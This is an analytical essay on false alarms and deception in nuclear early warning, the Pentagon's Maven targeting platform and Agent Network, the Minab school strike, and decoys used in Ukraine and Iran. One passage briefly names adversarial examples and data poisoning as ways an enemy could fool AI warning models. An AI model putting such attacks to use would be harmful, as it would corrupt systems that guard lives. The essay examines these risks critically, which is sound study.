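Even a small overlap in what can fool two sensors removes most of the benefit of having the second. This is why missile warning relies on satellites and radars, which work on different physical principles. Sunlight on a cloud can look like the heat of a missile's engine to a satellite, but it gives the radar no missile to detect. Waiting for the radar takes time, because it can't confirm an attack until the missiles come into view.

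In 1984 the Soviet Union added a satellite over the Atlantic that watched the same missile fields from another direction, so a cloud could not reflect the sun into both sensors at once. This dealt with the probable cause of Petrov's alarm, but the two infrared satellites could still share other weaknesses, such as faulty software.

Radar can raise a false alarm too. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway that looked like an American submarine-launched missile. It was heading away from Russia, but Forden and colleagues explain that a missile on that path could have carried warheads meant to blind the radars before a larger attack. A single missile could therefore seem threatening, which is a reason to be careful with Petrov's rule about five missiles. Russian satellites watching the American missile fields detected no launches, and the researchers think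 this helped persuade Russia's leaders that no attack was under way.

Russia may now have less of this protection. Headlines in Podvig's *Blog archive* on early warning describe the satellites as apparently down to three in March 2025 and "not in good shape" that December, though a January 2026 headline adds that they "may not be dead yet".

### Where two sensors meet

Good sensors can't prevent a false alarm that starts later in the warning system. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a Soviet attack into an American warning computer. Officials discovered the mistake when they checked the raw satellite data.

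The following June, a 47-cent computer chip caused two more American alarms, which Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs from declassified documents. NORAD, the command that collected data from all the warning sensors, continuously sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, to show that the circuits were working. The chip began inserting the digit 2 at random. On 3 June a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines, although the sensors showed no attack. The alarm lasted about half an hour.

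Three days later the fault returned, and the crews started their engines again even though NORAD was already investigating it. Strategic Air Command took 13 minutes to stand down after the other centres had ended their conference. Its staff could see data directly from some of the satellites and radars but still gave a lot of weight to the faulty display. Podvig blames procedures that were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute and that included no step for officers to follow if they did not trust the machine.

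A deceiver would look for a weak point that the satellites and radars share, such as the link that carries their data, the software that combines the data or the people who read the result. A Senate report on the 1980 alarms raised the possibility that an enemy might insert false data to create enough confusion to make the warning system ineffective. An enemy could also launch a real rocket as a decoy, which would produce both heat and a radar echo.

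### The KGB's index

The calculation also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If leaders put the daily chance at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, one alarm from the same sensor raises their estimate to about 50 per cent. The match with Petrov's estimate is a coincidence. The example shows how much more convincing a false alarm can be when leaders already fear war.

The KGB's programme was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Much of the public information about the programme's computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board for the US president. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that publishes declassified documents, obtained the review after a 12-year effort.

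The KGB began using the model in 1979. It contained 40,000 elements, some weighted more heavily than others. The Board did not have the list, but reported that the elements came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The model produced a single number for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100.

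| Soviet power (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and military chiefs would warn that they could not guarantee Soviet security |

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, reportedly received results once a month. The review includes a claim, whose source is blacked out, that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of falling below 40. However, the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the model, and it could not tell how much the results influenced decisions.

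The KGB inferred the danger of attack from the index, which measured relative strength, by assuming that the United States might strike if it got far enough ahead. A weak Soviet economy could therefore move the index toward a warning even if the Americans had made no preparations for war. The index's factors also came from the Second World War, so it relied heavily on one earlier war, fought mostly without nuclear weapons. The Board suspected that a scientific-looking number appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

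### Reports that headquarters wanted

In 1981 the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, ordered its foreign stations to look for signs of an attack. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. A long run of reports with no warning signs could have been useful evidence against an attack.

The list of signs was broad. It included movements of money, gold and rare paintings, and later activity at banks, slaughterhouses and post offices. Headquarters also wanted to know about blood drives, so the London station sent a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which headquarters praised as especially interesting. In March 1984 the head of the station had an officer forward a newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. It reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance".

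None of the London station's political reporting officers believed an attack was close. Two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken, and they thought the station's own alarmist reports might be partly to blame. Moscow's fears led it to request more information, and the answers then seemed to justify those fears. The praise for the blood-donor story rewarded reports for matching what headquarters already believed, much as a trust score based on agreement with the majority would.

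Britain held many blood drives in peacetime, so the likelihood ratio of one local campaign was probably close to 1. The reports also went to Moscow without specific sources, so it was hard to notice when several repeated the same newspaper story.

Most of this error came from the people who asked for the reports and those who wrote them, but the United States may have added to it. The FBI told the Board that American agencies had used double agents to pass on material that the Soviet Union could have read as a sign of American plans to attack first. The Board did not investigate whether this material affected Soviet thinking.

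The Board concluded that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an attack. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put air units in East Germany and Poland on alert. American intelligence estimates from 1984 had dismissed the fear as propaganda. Other documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that some leaders were only "rattling their pots and pans" to gain an advantage, such as stopping new American missiles in Europe. The Board admitted that its evidence was incomplete. Some of it came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who defected to Britain. He knew the reporting from London well but had less direct knowledge of what the Politburo believed.

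The Board also worried that American analysts had explained away facts that did not fit their view. It wanted them to present several explanations, each with an estimate of how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. By that standard, the United States should have taken Soviet fear seriously even if propaganda was the more likely explanation.

### AI in early warning by 2026

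Computers made the first assessment of an attack long before modern AI. Podvig writes that Oko's designers were particularly proud of having computers do this instead of people. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes current American early-warning systems as semi-automated and says AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* states that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the warning process now depends on trained models.

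The main argument for using AI is speed. Soviet planners calculated that American Pershing II missiles in Europe would leave Moscow about eight minutes of warning. Software that compares satellite and radar data almost instantly would give people more of that time to think. It could also catch human slips by flagging, for example, a display that shows 200 missiles when every sensor shows none, though ordinary software could do that too. A trained model might be more useful for recognising sunlit clouds. Forden and colleagues note that Russia processed its satellite data on the ground and so had a detailed record of natural phenomena to learn from.

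There is no similar record of real attacks. Developers can use test launches to train a model to recognise a missile, but they would have to simulate a large nuclear strike based on their own guesses about how one would begin. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 conferences a year about possible missile launches, and none involved an attack on the United States. A model trained on those cases could get a perfect score by always answering "no attack".

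Developers would also struggle to show that false alarms were rare enough. In the example above, two independent sensors would both give false alarms on about one day in a million. Ten years without such a joint false alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate was below about one day in 1,200.

AI also gives an enemy new ways to cause a false alarm or hide an attack, such as adversarial examples and data poisoning. If one model interprets both satellite and radar data, a flaw in that model could undo the benefit of two kinds of sensor. Podvig asks what would have happened in 1980 if the screen had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of a suspicious number. Calling NORAD might not have helped if its staff did not know how the system had reached its answer. Even with a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, the person in control would face this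 problem.

AI could also make a false alarm more convincing even if it isn't part of the warning system. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers feared that American AI could help the United States find and strike China's nuclear missiles. If Chinese leaders came to expect such a strike, they would have more reason to believe a false alarm.

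## The Maven Smart System and the war with Iran

Journalists have uncovered much more about Project Maven, the US military's main AI programme for finding and striking targets, than about AI in nuclear warning. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to look for objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a command platform from the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

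The platform is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or advises human decision-makers but does not itself use force. The military maintains that a person approves every strike, though the order can go out from the same screen that displayed the target.

### From data feeds to a strike order

In 2024 US Central Command drew on 179 data sources through the Maven Smart System. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The feeds include drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system can also take in social media posts and mobile phone location data.

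Suppose a drone films a missile launcher. A computer-vision model, a program trained to recognise objects in images, labels the launcher and puts a yellow box around it. The launcher then appears on a map that all users share. Friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones appear in blue. An analyst checks the label and accepts or rejects it.

If an officer selects the launcher as a target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The officer can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* adds that the system checks how each aircraft is loaded and which friendly personnel are nearby. The officer then orders the strike and watches the result on the sensor feeds.

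Before Maven, officers moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led the project, estimated that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Having 179 feeds is much less protection against deception than it sounds, because many of them may repeat one mistaken database entry, as the ship-tracking websites repeated one station's false positions. Some are also easy to fake, especially social media posts. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that his staff had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. He did not explain how they check a new source for false data, or what the software does when one source contradicts the rest.

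### Finding a target and judging a threat

Officials use the word "threat" loosely when they talk about Maven. On 2 February 2024, American aircraft carried out more than 85 strikes on seven sites in Iraq and Syria, and algorithms had helped narrow down the targets. In Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, says computer vision was used "to identify where there might be threats". Moore is describing how to find equipment, but a threat level also depends on intent, and a picture of a launcher gives little idea of whether its crew is about to fire.

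| Part of the system | What it does | Does it estimate threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Finds and labels objects such as tanks and aircraft | No, though the label is evidence of capability |
| Change detection | Highlights equipment that has moved or built up, which may mean a new base | Partly, because it describes a situation |
| Target lists | Sort targets by type and rank them by strategic importance | No |
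| Strike options | Rank American weapons for a given target | No |
| Language models | Search and summarise data, and help analysts interpret what the enemy intends | Yes, as advice to an analyst |

A target can have high strategic importance but pose little threat, or the reverse. An enemy headquarters may be the most important target in a region even if it can't attack anyone. An obsolete launcher with a missile ready to fire is an urgent threat, though it has little strategic value.

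Outsiders can't tell whether any part of Maven calculates a single threat rating, or how the system weighs strategic importance. By contrast, anyone can look up how many points the navy algorithm added for flying at 500 knots. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that the Pentagon keeps the project's budget classified and has for years exempted the project from freedom-of-information requests.

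### Language models and Agent Network

The language models came later. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyses American satellite imagery, told Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible responses. They can also search thousands of image detections for patterns over time. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview from the fourth week of the war, Manson said the language models were speeding up the steps around finding targets in images, but not finding the targets themselves.

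Anthropic's Claude was the first of these models. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use it to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. This saves a lot of staff work, but it lets an early mistake carry into later lists. If a launcher is wrongly reported as intact, it may appear on the next list and be targeted with another missile. The government later barred Anthropic in a dispute over contract limits and turned to OpenAI and other companies.

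In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project that uses AI agents. These are programs, usually based on language models, that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for an instruction at each one. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The project builds on Palantir's software and Lumbra's tools for coordinating agents. Its partners are the Pacific, Southern and European Commands.

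Officially, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. This clearly excludes an agent that fires a weapon on its own, but it is less clear what "select" covers. An agent that reads thousands of reports and offers three options has already decided which reports matter and which options the commander will never see. If one of the reports it relied on is a deception, the commander may be choosing among three sensible responses to something that never happened. The department promised rigorous testing but gave no results in the announcement.

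### How often the software was right

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are now dated. In tests, the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* takes both figures from Bloomberg's reporting of early 2024, part of which is reproduced in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The software was trained mostly on desert data and did worse in other environments.

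Reports on the accuracy of Maven's first versions disagree widely. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim of about 80 per cent accuracy a week into the first combat trials in the Middle East. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that early detections were wrong more than half the time. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article in The Intercept, cites the same book for an accuracy of under 30 per cent, and at times under 10 per cent, for the first models in new terrain and uncertain conditions.

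Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of accuracy. If an area contains 100 tanks and the software marks 60 of them, it has found 60 per cent of the tanks. If it also marks 140 lorries and rocks as tanks, only 60 of its 200 marks, or 30 per cent, are correct. The first figure matters more to an officer who fears missing an attack, and the second to people living near lorries that could be struck by mistake. None of the published summaries makes clear which figure it gives.

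An analyst who checks the 200 marks can remove the false ones but won't find the 40 unmarked tanks without searching the whole image again. An enemy's camouflage may therefore need to fool only the software, even if a person looking at the same image would have seen through it.

The war in Ukraine showed how quickly the software could improve. Manson recalled that in early 2022 it was not adapted to snow or to tanks. The Americans collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as examples. The models then began to detect objects. This is encouraging, but the retraining depended on having many real tanks to learn from, and an enemy can change how its vehicles look afterward.

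CSIS reports that the platform has by all accounts improved dramatically since 2024, but it gives no newer accuracy rate, and Stanley did not give Congress one either. Image recognition in general has advanced a great deal, so 60 per cent is probably much too low for today's software in clear conditions. Its performance in snow or smoke, or against an enemy trying to fool it, is still a matter of guesswork.

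### Thirteen thousand targets

Official claims about Maven in the war with Iran are mostly about speed and volume. Stanley testified that the system had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets. The White House gave the same total for the first 38 days. According to Klare, the total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, which together make up less than 40 per cent of it.

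The pace of the campaign dropped quickly. Manson mentioned about 1,000 targets on the first day and 6,000 within ten days. If those figures are right, American forces averaged about 560 a day for the next nine days and about 250 a day for the four weeks after that. GZERO Media (2026), also citing Manson, reports that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day without language models and 5,000 with them. The campaign therefore used only a fraction of the higher capacity. The limit was more likely the supply of weapons, aircraft or worthwhile targets than the speed of the software.

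Stanley's testimony also gives two very different accounts of the gain in speed. He said in one passage that targeting went from "days into seconds", and in another that the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. These may refer to different stages of the process, but he did not define either.

The number of targets struck does not measure accuracy, because a missile launcher, a decoy and a school would each add one to the count. If 99 per cent of the 13,000 targets had been correct, 130 would have been wrong. The White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate, while The New York Times and others reported the destruction of civilian buildings. The total also does not measure Maven's contribution, because military planners may have chosen many of the first day's targets well before the war, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes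 used AI.

The figures also reveal little about how carefully people checked the targets, because the number of reviewers is not public. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would be too fast for a single officer to examine them properly, but 50 teams working in parallel could spend 72 minutes on each. Manson spoke to an army targeting officer who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as suggestions appeared, with little idea of why the software had made them. His account was not specifically about Iran, but it clearly describes how automation bias could develop.

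### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. Klare puts the death toll at over 170, while a UN mission reported 157. The mission also found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that investigators had found the United States responsible. By late September, the US government had not publicly accepted this finding.

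The school stood on land that was once part of a military base. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. China's state broadcaster CCTV (2026), in *五角大楼调查人员* (Pentagon investigators), took these details from an American news report quoting US officials. None of the accounts suggests that Iran disguised the site. The sensors had recorded the school correctly, but people mishandled the information.

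AI's role is harder to establish. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he still calls AI's role unclear.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. According to this summary, Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. The headline is too strong, because AI is one of four causes. According to CCTV, some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson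 replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the Minab site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence.

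The early and later accounts conflict less than they appear to. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people failed to update a record, the software passed it on, and other people assumed that the software had checked it. On this account, the software did not mistake a picture of a school for a picture of a barracks. Maven's map can display a school in blue only if one of its databases lists the building as a school. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, an officer relying on the same outdated record would have had nothing to check it against.

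The investigation, if the Pentagon releases it, could show whether Maven generated the recommendation or only displayed a target already on a list, and how long anyone spent looking at the site. Until then, we can reasonably say that AI probably contributed to the failure to catch the error, but not that it caused the strike.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Minab is a single case. To look for a broader pattern, Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, and The Intercept compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. The comparison appeared in November 2026, and Namir Shabibi wrote up the results in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) and, for Airwars, in *Maven's dawn* (2026).

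According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The study counts alleged American strikes and reported civilian casualties in the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny reports all the figures in the table except deaths per strike, which are calculated from the others.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
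| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians, in the last row, represents roughly 9 strikes before and a little over 30 after. With numbers that small, the change in that share could easily be due to chance.

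American policy also changed. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted stricter Obama-era rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The "before" period includes nine months under the new rules, but the comparison still can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the software.

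Maven's arrival date is also a poor guide to when troops began using it. Kraus describes how special operations troops in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and came to use it only over time, with a contractor's help. Maven may therefore have had no influence on strikes for part of the "after" period.

Who carried out some of the strikes is also in doubt. According to a critique in Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, the broad criteria behind Airwars' data for 2023 attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The new study's minimum for four years alone is 104, so the study seems to include strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility.

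Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the secrecy around AI makes its role nearly impossible to establish. His more modest conclusion is that no evidence shows Maven reduced civilian harm or made strikes more accurate. The Somali figures support that conclusion but are much too weak to show that Maven increased the harm.

### The case for Maven

The system's defenders first point to the amount of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images. Without software to sort the images, people will never see most of them, including some that would reveal a hidden launcher or a playground.

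They also point to efficiency. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an American targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from Georgetown University, describes this as artillery efficiency equal to the best in recent history. The result is impressive, but it measures speed and labour in exercises, where no civilians live near the targets.

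During the war in Ukraine, Maven helped the corps pass Ukrainian forces 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus. Brigadier General John Cogbill of Central Command has said that "shortening kill chains is universally good". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. His argument is strong for a rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but much weaker for a building like the one in Minab, which would still have been there after an analyst had looked at a new photograph.

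Some defenders believe AI will save civilians. One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten people killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". Both claims are guesses about what software would have done. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, which is also hard to check without data on individual strikes.

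There is better evidence that Maven detects things people miss. During one American raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human observers had seen. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that was wrongly judged to be a threat.

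Minab is one of the defenders' better arguments, because the information that could have saved the school already existed in a system that the main database could not access. A platform designed to combine data could sensibly have connected the two. But it would also have needed a rule for when one record lists a military site and another lists a school, such as holding the target back until someone had examined a recent image.

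## Decoys in Ukraine and Iran

No one is known to have disguised the school in Minab, but both armies in Ukraine build decoys, and the United States has flown decoy aircraft over Iran. Sensors work correctly when they detect a decoy. Radar measures a real echo, and a camera photographs a real object. The mistake comes later, when software or a person decides what the object is.

| Decoy | Sensor it is meant to fool | What it costs and what it can draw out | Public evidence |
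|---|---|---|---|
| Inflatable or wooden launcher | Cameras on drones and satellites | Cheap materials against a missile | Good evidence of use, but no reliable count of missiles wasted |
| Aircraft painted on an airfield | Cameras looking straight down | Paint against a missile or attack drone | No reliable count |
| Heater or radio transmitter | Infrared cameras and radio direction finders | A modest extra cost to make a false target convincing | Armies now add them, which suggests plain decoys stopped working |
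| Gerbera or Parodiya drone | Air-defence radar | A fraction of an armed drone's price against an interceptor missile | Ukrainian counts of drones launched and lost |
| ADM-160 | Air-defence radar | A small jet against a missile, or against a radar that reveals itself | Wreckage proves use, not success |

### Launchers that cannot fire

After the United States supplied HIMARS rocket launchers in 2022, Ukraine deployed decoy launchers to protect the real ones. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a study for the think tank New America based partly on visits to Ukraine, also describes decoy artillery, radars and armoured vehicles. Ryan and Singer write that armies had made little use of decoys since the Second World War.

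War on the Rocks, an American defence site, judges that Ukraine's rudimentary decoys confused Russian forces in 2022. It is much harder to know how many missiles hit them. Ukraine has reason to claim a high number and Russia a low one, and an outsider trying to confirm a hit would need to find the remains of both the decoy and whatever struck it. Even a confirmed hit would not prove that the Russians were fooled, because they might have doubted that the launcher was real and fired to be safe.

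There is better evidence that the decoys had to improve. Ryan and Singer report that simply placing a decoy no longer works. It now needs a fake heat source for infrared cameras to detect, occasional transmissions for radio receivers to pick up, and vehicle tracks leading to and from it, because an analyst might notice if a heavy lorry in a field had left no marks on the grass. A painted aircraft fails most of these tests because it has no height, heat or radar echo of its own. A Ukrainian officer who had commanded a tank brigade for four years told the researchers that what worked a year earlier no longer did.

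Radio transmitters can also imitate a headquarters. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* describes how the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy in training, locates command posts by their radio emissions and passes the positions to its artillery. The article recommends deception as a defence. These exercises show that a real headquarters reveals its position by transmitting, but they do not show that a false one would draw fire away from it.

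Some decoys use sound to deceive people. Before an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped speakers behind Russian lines that played recordings of Ukrainian voices. The attacking force, made up entirely of robots, took the trench. The Russians were also facing an unfamiliar kind of attack from an unexpected direction, so it is impossible to tell how much the voices contributed.

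### Decoy drones among armed ones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with drones based on the Iranian Shahed, which carries explosives and flies into its target. Two decoys, the Gerbera and the Parodiya ("parody"), fly alongside them. UNITED24 Media's *Why Russia's Shahed Drones Are Now Deadlier and Harder Than Ever* describes both as made of plywood, foam and basic electronics. According to Ukrainian News' *Russian armed forces launch about 50% of false targets for air defense*, the Parodiya looks like a Shahed on radar because it carries Luneburg lenses. These lenses focus radar waves and reflect them back to their source, so a small wooden aircraft can return as strong an echo as a larger one.

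Estimates of the share of decoys vary:

- In February 2025, a Ukrainian air force representative put it at 50 per cent in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (2025).
- Re: Russia (2025), a site that analyses Russian affairs, gave a figure of around half that July.
- In October 2025, the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat put it at 40 per cent in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.
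- The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that armed drones could make up as much as 80 per cent when Russia launched only a limited number.

Ukraine's air force and military intelligence supplied much of this information, so the estimates are less independent than they look. As the side under attack, Ukraine sees the drones arrive but can't inspect each one.

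Counting drones that vanish from radar as decoys raises the apparent share of armed drones shot down, although the label may often be correct. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025) gives the air force's figures for the night of 6–7 May 2025. Russia launched 187 drones, the defenders shot down 81 Shahed types, and 64 decoys disappeared from radar without causing damage. That leaves 42 drones. If the 64 were all decoys and the rest were all armed, the defenders shot down 66 per cent of the armed drones. If the 64 were also armed, and crashed or lost their way, the figure was only 43 per cent.

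The Institute, a Washington research group, counted 5,131 launches and 886 hits in December 2025, a hit rate of 17.27 per cent. If 40 per cent of the launches were decoys that could not count as hits, about 29 per cent of the armed drones got through. Outside tallies like this usually start from the air force's daily reports, so they are a better check on its arithmetic than on how it classified the drones.

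None of these figures shows how many missiles the decoys drew out, which is the main thing Russia would want to know.

A drone can also be both a decoy and a weapon. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia uses cheap decoy drones to overload Ukraine's air defense* reports an assessment by Ukrainian military intelligence that the Gerbera can carry a payload similar to an attack drone's. UNITED24 Media, which is backed by the Ukrainian government, writes that many decoys are unarmed but some carry small warheads or reconnaissance equipment. Software can therefore correctly identify a drone as a Gerbera without determining how dangerous it is.

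### American decoys over Iran

The American ADM-160, or Miniature Air Launched Decoy, is a small jet that a larger aircraft releases in flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the B-52H bomber and the F-16 fighter are meant to carry it, and it mimics the way strike aircraft fly. Griessel (2026), in *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets*, says the aim is to make enemy radars track aircraft that don't exist.

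This kind of decoy can succeed even if nobody fires at it. A radar that is switched off is hard to find, but if its crew turns it on to track a false bomber, it reveals its position and signal to anyone listening.

In September 2026, *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) called newly found wreckage the clearest evidence yet that American forces were using the decoy against Iran. The title links the wreckage to spying on Iran's air defences. The wreckage shows that at least one ADM-160 flew there, but not what happened to it. If an Iranian missile hit the decoy, it succeeded by drawing the missile. If it ran out of fuel, the Iranians may have ignored it or never seen it. The United States would know from its own recordings which radars responded, but it has no reason to publish them.

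The following month Iran claimed to have recovered an American target drone intact. Armies normally use these drones as practice targets for their own gunners. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, suggests it would be useful for provoking Iran's air defences and collecting intelligence on them. This purpose is plausible, but the explanation depends on Iran's claim about where the drone came from.

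Iran also says its decoys have worked. *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, claims that American strike footage shows attacks on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys, and argues that the United States had run out of real targets. Press TV has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a video of an explosion rarely shows what a crate contained. An empty crate also isn't necessarily a decoy, because Iran may not have meant it to look full.

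### The price of a shot

Defense One (2026) reported in March that missiles were shooting down Iranian drones that cost "in the low five figures". Some of the missiles cost 20 or 40 times as much. If a drone costs $35,000, a missile at 20 times that price costs $700,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, used the $35,000 figure in remarks reported by Janes.

Suppose an enemy launches 100 drones in the proportions Ihnat described, 60 armed and 40 decoys, and the defenders fire one missile at each.

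- The defenders spend $70 million, of which $28 million goes on decoys.
- The 40 decoys cost at most $1.4 million, even if each is as expensive as an armed drone.
- Each dollar spent on decoys therefore draws out at least $20 worth of missiles. Since a plywood drone costs only a fraction of a Shahed, the true ratio would be considerably higher.

The result depends heavily on the price of the drone. UNITED24 Media reports that Russia paid Iran about $193,000 for each Shahed in 2023. At that price, a $700,000 missile costs less than four times as much as the drone.

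The exchange also leaves out the damage the drone would have done. If every missile hits and every armed drone would otherwise reach its target, it is worth shooting at a drone known to be armed when the drone would do more than $700,000 of damage. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the drone is a decoy, the armed version would have to do about $1.17 million of damage to justify the same shot. The shot is still worthwhile to protect a power station, but it may not be to protect a warehouse.

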